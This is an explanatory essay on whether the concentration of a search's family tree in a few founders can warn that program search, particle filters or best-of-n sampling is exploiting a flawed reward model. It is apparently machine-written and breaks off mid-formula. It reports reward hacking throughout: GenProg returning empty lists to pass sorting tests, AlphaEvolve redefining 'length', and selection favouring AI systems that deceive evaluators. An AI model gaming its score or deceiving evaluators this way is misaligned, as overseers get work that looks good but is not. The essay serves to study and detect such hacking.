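# Ancestry concentration as a warning sign that search is exploiting a reward model

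## Search, imperfect scores and family trees

Many AI systems search for answers by generating a batch of candidates, scoring each one, and building the next batch on the highest scorers. A candidate can be a piece of code, a half-finished chain of reasoning, the settings of a neural network or a whole AI agent. When each new candidate derives from an earlier one, the record of parents and children forms a family tree. *Ancestry concentration* is the degree to which the current candidates descend from few starting points.

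The scores that steer these searches are imperfect, and a candidate that exploits a flaw in the score can crowd out its competitors and fill the tree with its descendants. A sudden takeover by one family could therefore serve as an easily monitored warning that the search has found such a flaw. The warning's reliability depends on how often families take over for other reasons.

### How a search produces a tree

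*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes the loop used by systems that evolve programs with a language model, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. The system picks a parent program from a stored pool based on its score. It gives the language model a prompt containing the parent's code, a description of the problem and some instructions, and the model returns a change to the code. An automatic evaluator runs the changed program and computes a score. The system adds the program and its score to the pool, then repeats the loop hundreds or thousands of times. This process doesn't depend on language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) points out that evolution can happen wherever replication, variation and selection are all present, including inside a computer.

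The system can build a family tree just by recording each candidate's parent. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, collected these records, along with prompts and scores, for 121 runs containing 10,672 distinct programs. A candidate's chain of parents back to the start is its *lineage*. *Phylotrack* (2024), a code library for simulated evolution, tracks lineages using the births and deaths that the simulation reports to it. By default, it deletes the records of lineages that have died out. This doesn't affect the shares and dates discussed below, which need only the living candidates and their ancestors, but it removes the evidence about any exploit that appeared, spread a little and vanished.

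A central record of ancestry is harder to keep when a search runs on many machines. *Analysis of Phylogeny Tracking Algorithms for Serial and Multiprocess Applications* (2024) describes a workaround in which each candidate carries a string of random fingerprints that its offspring inherit and extend. The first mismatch between two candidates' fingerprints limits how recently they can have shared an ancestor.

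### When the score and the goal come apart

Lehman and colleagues describe GenProg, a program that uses evolution to repair other programs. Researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and a set of tests that checked whether the output numbers were in order. GenProg changed the sorting program so that it always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list has nothing out of order.

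The *proxy score* is the number the search selects on, here the count of tests passed. The *true objective* is what the designers want, a program that sorts. Designers can usually only estimate the true objective, using a stricter or held-out measure that the search never selects on. For example, they could run the sorting program on new lists and check that the output contains every number. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy score by exploiting its flaws, without a matching gain in the true objective. The empty list is a clear case.

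*Overoptimization* describes a whole run in which selection on the proxy has become so strong that the true objective stops improving or gets worse. Suppose GenProg had first found patches that fixed real faults, so that the program passed more tests and also sorted more lists. Further selection for passed tests could still end with a program that returns an empty list, which gets a perfect score but sorts nothing. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that for a broad class of sampling methods, the expected true reward either moves in one direction as selection gets stronger or changes direction exactly once. They also stress the winner's curse, which is that the highest of many estimates is usually an overestimate. Ordinary error in a score can therefore produce overoptimization without any clever trick.

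Researchers disagree on where reward hacking begins. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition, in which optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) judges performance against the system before optimization, while Khalaf and colleagues judge it against the best point reached along the way. For example, a sorting program might handle 60% of new lists at the start, 90% at its peak and 75% at the end, while its test score rises throughout. Khalaf and colleagues would count the decline from 90% to 75% as hacking, but *Correlated Proxies* would not, since 75% is still above 60%. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) uses a broader description, improved measured performance without a corresponding improvement in the intended objective. This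 suits family trees better because a lineage can win through an exploit and still be better than the program it started from.

The gap appears in real runs. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs that had evolved on the public scores of programming-contest problems and rescored them on the contest's held-out private tests. On one problem, two search frameworks had both raised their public scores, but one gained 1,606 private rating points and the other lost 1,610.

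### Measuring concentration

A *founder* is a candidate present at a chosen starting point, and it may have later descendants. Suppose a search now holds 16 candidates that trace back to four founders, with 10, 3, 2 and 1 descendants.

The simplest measure is the number of surviving founders, which is four. It treats the founder with ten descendants and the founder with one as equals. The largest founder share, 10/16 or 62.5%, captures the dominance of the leading family but ignores how the rest divides up. The *effective number of founders* uses all the shares. Write each founder's share as p, square the shares, add them, and divide one by the total:

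effective number of founders = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄²)

With shares of 0.625, 0.1875, 0.125 and 0.0625, the squares add up to about 0.445, so the effective number of founders is about 2.25. If each founder had left four descendants, it would have been exactly 4. The sum of squares is the chance that two random draws from the 16 candidates, with replacement, lead back to the same founder. Papers often report only the largest share, s, but this is enough to place the effective number between 1/s and 1/s², which here means between 1.6 and 2.56.

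The idea comes from the study of captive animal populations in zoos. *Analysis of founder representation in pedigrees* (Lacy, 1989) introduced "founder equivalents", the number of equally contributing founders that would give the same genetic diversity as the population being studied.

Another measure is the time back to the latest common ancestor. Two lineages traced backwards may meet, which is called *coalescence*. The latest common ancestor of the whole population is the candidate at which all the lineages have first met. McPhee and Hopper named this ancestor "Eve" in *Analysis of genetic diversity through population history*, a study of genetic programming, which evolves small programs by swapping their parts. When there was an Eve, it was on average roughly the 8,100th program created, around generation 16 of 50. The date is informative, but a single candidate can change it greatly.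 If 15 of 16 candidates descend from a program created last week and the other comes from an old branch, the latest common ancestor moves back to where that branch joins the rest, even though one family makes up nearly the whole population.

All the founder measures depend on which ancestors count as founders. Suppose the four founders were variants of a single seed program, and nine parents in the most recent round produced the 16 candidates, seven with two offspring each and two with one. The measures would then give very different values for the same tree, depending on whether the seed program, the four variants or the nine parents counted as founders.

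| Starting point | Surviving founders | Largest share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seed program | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| The four variants | 4 | 62.5% | 2.25 |
| The latest parents | 9 | 12.5% | 8.5 |
| The candidates themselves | 16 | 6.25% | 16 |

The system that Ishibashi and colleagues built starts with one seed program in its database, so ancestry measured from the seed is totally concentrated throughout every run. A useful alarm has to measure from later founders, such as the programs present a fixed number of rounds earlier, and use the same rule for every run being compared.

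If each candidate has one parent, moving the starting point back can only merge families, so the effective number falls or stays the same. With two parents, it can rise. In *The value of using probabilities of gene origin to measure genetic variability*, Boichard, Maignel and Verrier give the example of full siblings from two unrelated parents. The siblings have two effective founders if the count stops at the parents, four if it stops at the grandparents, and twice as many for each further generation. Searches that combine two programs into one therefore need a rule for dividing credit between the parents. McPhee and Hopper followed the parent that supplied the top of each program, and in 72 of 80 runs all 500 final programs traced back to a single initial program. When they counted every initial program that had contributed any material, the average was about six.

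### Kinship, resemblance and weights

Closely related candidates can look nothing alike. McPhee and Hopper note that, after enough swaps, a program can descend from an ancestor without sharing any material with it. Language models can weaken the link between ancestry and resemblance further by rewriting a whole program in one step. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 moments when a run had reached a new best score and, for each, gave the model the same prompt ten more times. The replays typically ran without trouble and recovered a median of 76% of the original score, but the programs were almost never identical to the originals. Unrelated candidates can also look alike if separate lineages arrive at the same trick. A family tree shows where candidates came from, but finding out what they contain requires examining the candidates themselves.

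*Effective sample size* (ESS) is easy to confuse with the effective number of founders because both are calculated as one divided by a sum of squares. But ESS uses the normalized weights that candidates receive at a single selection step, so it measures how unevenly that step favors them. If all 16 candidates in the example had equal weights, ESS would be 16, while the effective number of founders would still be 2.25. Repeated uneven steps do concentrate ancestry in fewer founders, but a single ESS value doesn't measure what happened in earlier steps.

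### From a takeover back to a hack

Put as an argument, the case for the alarm runs as follows:

1. A hack scores far above honest candidates.
2. Selection copies whatever scores highest.
3. The copies inherit the hack, so its descendants take over the population.
4. Therefore, a takeover suggests a hack.

The first three steps have support. Ishibashi and colleagues warn that a single hack with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and spread through the population. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that when agents redesign themselves, an exploit written into an agent's workflow passes to every descendant. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, calls reward hacking a frequent failure pattern. In one user's run, AlphaEvolve had defined a new type of list and changed what its "length" meant.

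The problem is the fourth step, which infers a hack from a takeover, when the first three only describe how a hack leads to a takeover. Honest improvement and chance can also produce takeovers, so how much a takeover should raise suspicion depends on how often they do.

Real improvement can also concentrate ancestry, because selection copies high-scoring programs whether the score comes from a breakthrough or a hack. Designers of program search expect early takeovers. Ishibashi and colleagues explain that a single population can settle too soon around an early high scorer, which is why many systems keep several separate "islands" of programs with occasional migration between them.

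In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that allows selection to be compared with chance. They put populations of 20 language-model agents through 25 rounds of arithmetic questions. The agents all used the same model and differed only in their system prompts (standing instructions). In the markets, agents that went bankrupt left, and new agents with reworded copies of prompts from the five most profitable survivors replaced them. One market fined wrong answers. Another charged for each token (word fragment) of output, and accuracy did not matter. A neutral condition had no money. Two random agents left each round, and random parents supplied the replacements. The figures are averages over ten runs.

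| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Surviving founders | Largest share | Removals per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% to 94% | 5.1 | 47% | 0.74 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 1.3 | 93% | 1.99 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 6.7 | 32% | 2 |

Accuracy collapsed in the token market, where one family took over nearly the whole population. This fits the idea that concentration is a warning sign, but the two markets also differed in turnover. The market with fines replaced about 18 agents per run and the token market about 50, and fewer replacements leave less room for a takeover. The neutral condition is a fairer comparison for the token market because it replaced agents at almost the same rate. A single founder accounted for the whole final population in eight of ten token runs and in none of the neutral runs. This is good evidence that selection concentrated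 the tree, but it doesn't show whether selection favored something good or bad. The market with fines also ended with fewer surviving founders than the neutral condition, despite far less turnover, and its agents had become much better at arithmetic. Pilgrim and colleagues say the token market result looks "somewhat like reward hacking" but note that they never specified a reward.

In the neutral row, where there were no scores to select on, about 13 of the 20 founders still lost all their descendants in 25 rounds. A search procedure's *neutral baseline* is the concentration it would produce if scores carried no information, and any measured concentration should be compared with it. McPhee and Hopper suspected that chance played a large part in their own 72 takeovers, together with "hitchhiking", in which useless material spreads because it sits in the same program as something useful. Only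 15 of their 80 runs found an optimal solution, so finding one cannot explain most of the takeovers.

A family can also take over through a mix of real usefulness and deception. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their successors while humans decide which ones get computing resources. If usefulness and the ability to deceive evaluators both add to a system's success, selection in the model favors both. The family tree would look the same whatever share of the winning family's lead came from deception.

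Finer measures of a tree's shape do not obviously make the inference reliable. Moreno, Rodriguez-Papa and Dolson (2024), in *Ecology, Spatial Structure, and Selection Pressure Induce Strong Signatures in Phylogenetic Structure*, simulated populations of 32,768 and varied the strength of selection. In their baseline, the better of two random candidates reproduced. In their simplest model, the average distance between living candidates on the tree fell both when they strengthened selection to the best of four and when they picked parents at random. It also fell when they divided the population into islands.

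## Particle filters: ancestry collapses even when the scores are right

A *particle filter* is a statistical method that tracks something hidden by keeping a population of guesses, scoring them against incoming data, and copying the ones that score well. Program search uses the same loop of copying and selection, but a particle filter's scores come from an explicit probability model. A researcher who runs the filter on data simulated from that model knows that the scores are right, so if one founder's descendants take over the population, a flawed score can't be the cause.

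### The bootstrap filter

Jacob, Murray and Rubenthaler (2013), in *Path storage in the particle filter*, tested their results on a model of plankton. The hidden state consists of the concentration of plant plankton, the concentration of the animal plankton that eat them, and the plants' current growth rate. Researchers can measure only the plants, and the measurements are noisy. The filter holds N *particles*, each a complete guess at the hidden state, and repeats three steps:

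1. **Propagate.** Each particle moves forward in time according to the model. The plants grow at a rate drawn at random for that particle, and the animals eat some of them.
2. **Weight.** A new measurement arrives. Each particle gets a weight proportional to how probable the measurement would be if that particle's guess were true. The filter then divides the weights by their total, so that they add up to one.
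3. **Resample.** The filter draws N new particles from the old ones, with chances equal to the weights. A particle with a high weight usually gets several copies, and one with a low weight often gets none. The copies all start the next round with equal weight.

This is the *bootstrap* particle filter, which Gordon, Salmond and Smith introduced in 1993. The weighted average of the particles estimates the current state. Copies of the same parent are identical only until the next propagation step, when each draws its own growth rate.

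### Weight degeneracy and path degeneracy

Without the resampling step, each particle's weight would be the product of its fits to every measurement so far. A particle that fits each measurement 10% worse than another would have about 0.5% of the other's weight after 50 measurements. Eventually one or two particles hold nearly all the weight and the rest are useless, which is called *weight degeneracy*. *Asymptotic genealogies of interacting particle systems* (Koskela, Johansen and colleagues, 2019) notes that without resampling, the variance of the estimates usually grows exponentially with the number of steps.

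Resampling fixes this by resetting the weights, but it also ends the lineage of every particle it doesn't copy. The further back you trace the current particles, the fewer distinct ancestors they have, until they all share one, which is called *path degeneracy*. Resampling less often slows this down but leaves the weights more uneven.

Path degeneracy mainly harms estimates of past states. If all 128 particles share one ancestor at step 10, the filter has only one sample of the state at step 10, even if its samples at step 100 vary widely. Jacob and colleagues point out that under mild conditions the error in estimating the current state doesn't grow over time, while the error in estimating the whole path typically grows at least quadratically.

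In an experiment on a simple model with 100 observations, Lee and Whiteley (2015, *Variance estimation in the particle filter*) split the error variance of the final estimate into the parts contributed by each step. Of a total of about 0.58 in their units, the last step contributed 0.48, the three before it 0.082, 0.012 and 0.0017, and the earlier ones almost nothing. A filter like this can lose all but one of its founders and still estimate the current state well.

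In a well-behaved particle filter, random movement soon erases most of what a particle inherited from a distant ancestor, but in program search a piece of code can pass unchanged through hundreds of rounds. A takeover in program search can therefore have lasting effects that it wouldn't have in such a filter.

### From uneven weights to shared parents

The two kinds of degeneracy are linked by a short calculation. In *multinomial* resampling, the simplest method, each new particle picks its parent independently, choosing particle i with probability wᵢ, its normalized weight. Two new particles both pick particle i with probability wᵢ². Adding this up over all the possible parents gives

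chance of a shared parent = w₁² + w₂² + … + w_N² = 1 / ESS

because ESS is defined as one divided by that sum. If 128 particles have equal weights, the chance is 1/128. If four particles share all the weight equally, it is 1/4.

If ESS stays the same at every step, two particles remain unrelated over 20 steps with probability (1 − 1/ESS)²⁰. That probability is about 0.53 when ESS is 32 and about 0.003 when ESS is 4. A rough effective number of founders is one divided by the probability that the two particles are related.

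Many filters use resampling methods that are less random than multinomial resampling. In *Simple conditions for convergence of sequential Monte Carlo genealogies with applications*, Brown, Jenkins and colleagues (2021) studied methods that randomly round each particle's expected number of offspring up or down, the best known of which is *systematic* resampling. A particle with an expected 2.3 offspring gets two with probability 0.7 and three with probability 0.3, whereas under multinomial resampling it could get none, or ten. They proved that, for any given weights, rounding never makes a shared parent more likely on average than multinomial resampling does.

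The table compares the two for 128 particles over 20 steps. The lower two rows show cases where 32 or 4 particles share all the weight equally at each step.

| ESS at every step | Multinomial: pair still unrelated | Multinomial: effective founders | Systematic: pair still unrelated | Systematic: effective founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (equal weights) | 0.85 | 6.6 | 1 | 128 |
| 32 | 0.53 | 2.1 | 0.62 | 2.6 |
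| 4 | 0.003 | 1.0 | 0.004 | 1.0 |

The top row is the neutral baseline, since equal weights carry no information. In that row, multinomial resampling reduces 128 founders to an effective number of 6.6 by chance alone, while systematic resampling gives every particle exactly one offspring, so all 128 founders survive. Six or seven effective founders after 20 steps would therefore be unremarkable under multinomial resampling but clear evidence of selection under systematic resampling. The choice of method makes little difference once the weights are very uneven.

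These figures assume that a particle gains nothing from belonging to a family that did well in the previous round. An inherited advantage breaks that assumption. Suppose one of 128 particles has a trait that makes its weight 1.5 times that of the others, and all its descendants inherit the trait. This ratio is modest, so ESS never falls below about 123. But the family's size relative to the rest grows by an average factor of 1.5 per round. If it survives the early rounds and grows at that rate, it makes up about 96% of the population after 20 rounds.

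This is a reason to watch the ancestry tree as well as the weights, because a hack that gives a small, heritable advantage could take over while the effective sample size (ESS) stays high throughout. But a real improvement with a small, heritable advantage could take over in the same way.

### How far back the common ancestor lies

Koskela and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the family trees of particle filters come to resemble the *Kingman coalescent*, a standard model from population genetics. In this model, each pair of lineages traced backwards merges at an average rate of once per unit of time, and no more than two lineages merge at once. With k lineages there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs that could merge, so mergers come quickly at first and slowly at the end. The average time back to the common ancestor of n particles is 2(1 − 1/n) units, which is one unit for two particles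 and almost two for a large sample. On average, the last two lineages therefore take more than half of the total time to merge.

The unit of time is the number of steps over which the chances that two particles share a parent add up to one. If ESS stays at 32, this is 32 steps under multinomial resampling. Two particles then have a common ancestor about 32 steps back on average, and a large sample has one about 64 steps back. The standard deviation for a large sample is about 34 steps, so two runs of the same filter could easily have common ancestors 30 and 100 steps back by chance. The step at which one founder takes over is therefore weak evidence when it comes from a single run.

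The theorem describes the limit as the number of particles grows, and the original version needs strong conditions:

- The order in which the filter lists offspring must carry no information about their parents. A random shuffle ensures this.
- No state may outscore another by more than a fixed factor.
- The chances of moving to any given region must be similar from every starting state, again up to a fixed factor.

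The last two usually hold only when the possible states lie in a bounded region, so Koskela and colleagues also simulated a filter that violated them, using 8,192 particles and four resampling methods. Over 1,000 runs of each method, the mean and variance of the time to the common ancestor still scaled as predicted, and filters with as few as 128 particles gave similar results. Brown and colleagues later replaced several of the theorem's technical requirements with one, that three-way mergers become negligible compared with two-way mergers as the population grows. They also extended the result to the rounding methods, except when the weights are constant and equal, in which case lineages never merge.

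Under these conditions, the time back to the common ancestor grows in proportion to the number of particles, N. Doubling N roughly doubles the time before all particles descend from one founder, but doesn't prevent it. Jacob and colleagues had earlier proved a looser upper bound, proportional to N log N, for the whole population. They describe the resulting tree as a long "trunk" with a small "crown" of recent branches. Storing the surviving history of a run of T steps therefore takes, on average, at most about T plus a multiple of N log N records, instead of T × N. *Ancestry Tree Clustering for Particle Filter Diversity Maintenance* (2025) describes a more compact version that deletes dead branches and merges any ancestor that has only one child with that child. This version never needs more than 2N records.

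The condition on scores matters most for reward hacking. A hack that scores far above everything else can parent most of the next generation, so many lineages merge in a single step. Such a merger is better evidence of an exceptional score than a slow drift towards one founder, which the Kingman model predicts even without one.

Correct scores can produce bursts too. When a measurement is far from what the particles predicted, only the few closest to it receive much weight. Lee and Whiteley tested a case like this with 100 observations, all zero except for an 8 in the middle. They estimated how much each step contributed to the error and moved particles to the steps that contributed most. This cut the variance of the filter's estimate of the data's overall probability by a factor of around 40, compared with less than two for ordinary data. The scores were right in both cases, but the one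 surprising observation made accurate estimation much harder.

### Estimating error from the tree

Statisticians already use these family trees to diagnose a different problem, which is how much a filter's answer would change if they ran it again with different random numbers. They could run the filter many times to find out, but that takes a lot of computation. *A general theory of particle filters in hidden Markov models* (Chan and Lai, 2013) showed how to estimate this from a single run.

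Their method labels each initial particle and passes the labels on to its descendants. It then compares families. In the form given by Olsson and Douc (2017), in *Numerically stable online estimation of variance in particle filters*, the calculation is:

1. Subtract the population average from each particle's value.
2. Add up these differences within each founder's family.
3. Square each family's total, add up the squares and divide by N.

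Dividing the result by N again gives the squared standard error of the average.

Suppose four particles have the values 1, 1, 3 and 3, with an average of 2. If each has a different founder, each family's deviation from the average is −1 or 1, so the squared deviations are all 1 and the variance estimate is 1. If one founder produced both 1s and another produced both 3s, the deviations add up to −2 and 2 within the two families, and the variance estimate rises to 2. Relatives tend to agree because they share ancestry, so their agreement is weaker evidence. The variance estimate depends on both the sizes of the families and how much they differ on the quantity of interest. Concentrated ancestry does little harm to the filter's own estimate if the remaining families all cover the same range of values.

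Lee and Whiteley derived a related estimate for the overall probability that the model assigns to the data. This one depends only on family sizes. Their formula can be rewritten using F, the effective number of founders. After n steps with N particles, where N is much larger than n,

relative variance ≈ (N/F − 1 − n) / N

Subtracting n removes the concentration expected from chance. If all the weights were equal, multinomial resampling alone would bring N/F − 1 to about n, and the estimated variance would be about zero. With 1,000 particles and 20 steps, chance alone would leave about 48 effective founders. If the tree has only 20 effective founders, N/F − 1 is 49, and subtracting n = 20 leaves 29. Dividing by the 1,000 particles gives a relative variance of about 0.029, or a standard error of about 17%.

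An alarm for AI searches would need a similar correction, matched to the search procedure. Lee and Whiteley's theory covers only multinomial resampling. Subtracting n would be wrong for systematic resampling, which produces no concentration when all scores are equal. Even with the right correction, excess concentration doesn't show whether the favored families were actually better.

These estimators fail when the tree collapses to a single family. Differences from an average add up to zero over the whole population, so that family's total is zero and so is Chan and Lai's estimate of the error. The filter then appears perfectly precise, although the tree no longer provides any information about its precision. Lee and Whiteley's estimate of the error in the probability of the data is 1 instead, whatever the true error. Olsson and Douc point out that using more particles or resampling less often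 only delays the collapse. *Adaptive online variance estimation in particle filters* (2022) notes that the estimates are already inaccurate and erratic when only a few founders remain.

Olsson and Douc address the collapse by counting founders from a fixed number of steps back, called the *lag*, instead of from the start of the run. A long lag brings back the collapse. A short one leaves out errors that entered earlier, but they proved that the resulting bias shrinks geometrically as the lag grows. In Lee and Whiteley's example, each step contributed only about a sixth or a seventh as much error as the step after it, so a short lag can be enough. *Adaptive online variance estimation in particle filters* adjusts the lag as the filter runs. *Variance estimation for Sequential Monte Carlo Algorithms* (2022) uses backward sampling, which considers all the earlier particles that could have led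 to a later one instead of only its recorded parent.

An alarm for program search also requires choosing a lag. If the lag is too long, every run looks taken over, and if it is too short, the alarm misses a family that is growing slowly. For particle filters, a theory of how fast old errors fade helps in choosing the lag, but program search has no equivalent because inherited code doesn't fade at a predictable rate.

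### High ESS in the wrong place

ESS is meant to be the number of direct draws from the target distribution that would give an equally accurate estimate. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) argues that the usual formula approximates this number poorly. The formula uses only the weights, not the particles' positions. After resampling, the weights are equal, so the formula gives N even if all N particles are copies of one particle in a region where the target has almost no probability.

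A target with two separate peaks causes a similar problem. If every particle sits near one peak, they can all have similar weights, so ESS can be close to its maximum even though the filter has missed half of the target. The family tree doesn't help much either, because we can use it to compare existing families, but it has no record of regions that no family has visited.

ESS also ignores what is being estimated. Elvira and colleagues consider samples drawn directly from a normal distribution, which all have equal weight, so ESS equals N. But if the aim is to estimate the chance of a value more than four standard deviations from the mean, 1,000 such samples will usually contain no examples. The formula can also give too low a value, so a low ESS doesn't prove failure. In one of their tests, the samples were more spread out than the target, which made the weights uneven and lowered the calculated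 ESS, but the estimate of the mean was better than direct sampling would have given.

All these diagnostics concern how well the particles represent the target distribution that the weights define, so even a perfect one wouldn't test whether that target is right. Suppose the instrument that measures plankton always reads 5% high, and the model assumes it is accurate. The filter's estimates will tend to be too high, while its ESS, family tree and estimated error look much as they would with a good instrument. Adding particles will only bring the estimates closer to the wrong value.

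When a particle filter guides a language model's reasoning, the reward model supplies the weights, so a flawed reward model is like the faulty instrument. If it overrates a certain kind of wrong answer, that answer becomes more probable under the target, and a filter that works well will find it more reliably. Many unrelated families could arrive at the same wrong answer, giving a diverse tree, a high ESS and a small estimated error.

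Particle filters provide one partial check on the model itself. The product of the average unnormalized weights from each step estimates the probability the model assigns to the data. If another model assigns the same data a much higher probability, the first model is probably wrong. This check works because the measurements come from outside the model. In a search guided by a reward model, the corresponding number is computed from the proxy scores, so a successful hack raises it.

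## Best-of-n sampling: overoptimization without a family tree

In a particle filter, one family can take over even when every score is right. Conversely, *best-of-n sampling* can exploit a flawed score without producing a family tree. In this method, a language model answers the same prompt n times, a reward model scores the answers, and the system returns the one with the highest score.

### The same concentration for every n

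The model draws each answer independently, so no answer derives from another. If the prompt counts as the founder, all the answers share it. If each answer counts as its own founder, selection leaves one survivor with a 100% share. Either way, the effective number of founders after selection is 1 for any n, even if the scores are random, so the measured concentration always equals the neutral baseline.

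The risk of hacking does depend on n. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies systems that discard answers a safety model rejects, then pick the remaining answer that a reward model scores highest. Suppose 1% of the language model's answers are unsafe, slip past the safety model and outscore every safe answer. The system returns an unsafe answer if it draws at least one of these, which has probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 4% for n = 4, 63% for n = 100 and 99% for n = 500. The paper also proves that this can happen even when both models' average errors are arbitrarily small, because a large enough sample will still include the rare answers they misjudge.

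### Measuring selection pressure

Researchers usually measure how strongly best-of-n selects by the *KL divergence* between its output and the model's ordinary output. This is the average, over selected answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely selection has made each answer. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The standard formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the KL divergence between best-of-n and ordinary sampling, we rank all possible answers by proxy score and let u be an answer's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Ordinary answers are spread evenly over u. The winner falls below a given u only if all n answers do, which has probability uⁿ, so the winner's density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over winners, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n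 − 1)/n.

The formula gives about 0.6 nats for n = 4, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 7.3 for n = 4,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound on the true divergence. The bound is nearly exact when the n samples are unlikely to include the same answer twice, as with long essays, but it can be far too high when answers repeat. If a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, selection can at most double the probability of the better one, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n is.

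The formula also does not depend on the quality of the scores. Best-of-1,000 gives 5.9 nats whether the reward model is perfect or useless, so finding out whether selection improves the true objective requires measuring that objective separately.

### How the true reward rises and falls

Later work builds on the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so the researchers used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the true objective. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on pairs of answers that the gold model had labeled. They then selected, from n answers, the answer that each proxy scored highest and recorded its gold score.

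The gold score first rose with n and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain over an unselected answer followed

gain = d(α − βd)

where α sets the initial slope and β sets how quickly the curve bends down. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β, which is four times the KL divergence. For example, if the peak came at 2 nats, or about n = 19, the whole gain would be gone at 8 nats, or about n = 8,100. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using values of n up to 1,000, then ran a new experiment with n up to 60,000, and the curve still fitted. β fell smoothly as the proxies got larger, so larger proxies withstood more selection.

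Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model to test how much additional training data helps. They varied the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, M, from 600 to 300,000, and for each M found the highest gold score at any n up to 8,192. This peak grew roughly as √(log M), which rises only from about 2.5 to 3.6 over that range. A fit using log M was almost as good in their main test, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

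The decline also appears on tasks with checkable answers, sometimes at small n. In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026), the proxy score on a set of exam questions kept rising while accuracy fell, with n ranging only from 2 to 48.

### When a fall is unavoidable

As n grows, the winning answer comes from closer to the top of the proxy ranking. Khalaf and colleagues used this to work out when hacking must occur. If true reward falls as answers approach the very top of the ranking, expected true reward must eventually fall as n increases.

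Their stronger result, that the expected true reward changes direction at most once, needs an extra condition. It holds if the true reward itself changes direction at most once along the proxy ranking, but not for every bounded reward, as they state it. Here is a counterexample:

| Position in the proxy ranking | True reward |
|---|---|
| Bottom 50% | 0 |
| Next 40% | 1 |
| Next 9.9% | 0 |
| Top 0.1% | 1 |

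The expected true reward is 0.40 for n = 1 and 0.61 for n = 3. It drops to about 0.05 for n = 45, when the winner usually comes from the flawed 9.9%. It then rises to 0.63 for n = 1,000, so a decline doesn't necessarily mean that a larger n would be worse.

HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' remedy, needs a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores, which it uses to find the n at which the expected true reward stops rising. It can also tune *soft best-of-n*, a variant that picks high scorers more often without always picking the top one. In one test, they made the proxy rank the top 5% of answers in reverse order. From about n = 50, tuned soft best-of-n produced about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. When a proxy was wrong throughout, the best setting was no selection at all. In a case like the table's, users would also have to check that HedgeTune had found the highest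 peak and not a trough.

Best-of-n can still be a good method when n is well chosen, even if a large n leads to hacking. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judged answers by how often they beat an ordinary answer from the same model. By this standard, best-of-n with a well-tuned n is optimal if the proxy usually ranks pairs of ordinary answers correctly. They also designed a variant whose guaranteed performance doesn't decay as n grows.

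### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

A reward model is most likely to be wrong about answers unlike those it was trained on, and a larger n produces more of them. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) therefore subtracted a penalty for unfamiliarity from each score, an approach known as *pessimism*. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. When the network predicts an answer's features badly, the answer is probably unusual, so it gets a larger penalty.

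The tests covered grade-school math (GSM8K), harder math (MATH-500) and a mix of difficult reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard), with n from 1 to 512. The small network had trained only on answers to grade-school problems. The table gives the highest accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
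| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline on grade-school math, to 1.5 points. On the harder sets, ignoring the reward model altogether worked best.

In one example, the reward model ranked a wrong answer first out of 1,000. The answer was long and orderly, but it confused two people in the question and ignored the required format. The penalty moved it down to 996th without using any record of ancestry. But the penalty measures how unfamiliar an answer is, not whether it is wrong, so it would be small for a flaw that is common in ordinary answers and could be large for an original correct answer.

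### Possible substitutes for ancestry

**Effective sample size.** Ordinary best-of-n gives all the weight to one answer, so its ESS is always 1. Soft best-of-n, introduced in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), gives each answer a weight proportional to e^(score/temperature) and picks one at random by weight. A temperature near zero gives ordinary best-of-n, while a very high one makes the choice almost uniform. ESS now varies between 1 and n, and it does limit the damage. Wachi and colleagues proved a general bound that, applied to a fixed pool of n answers, becomes

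chance of picking a flawed answer ≤ κ + √((n/ESS − 1) · κ(1 − κ))

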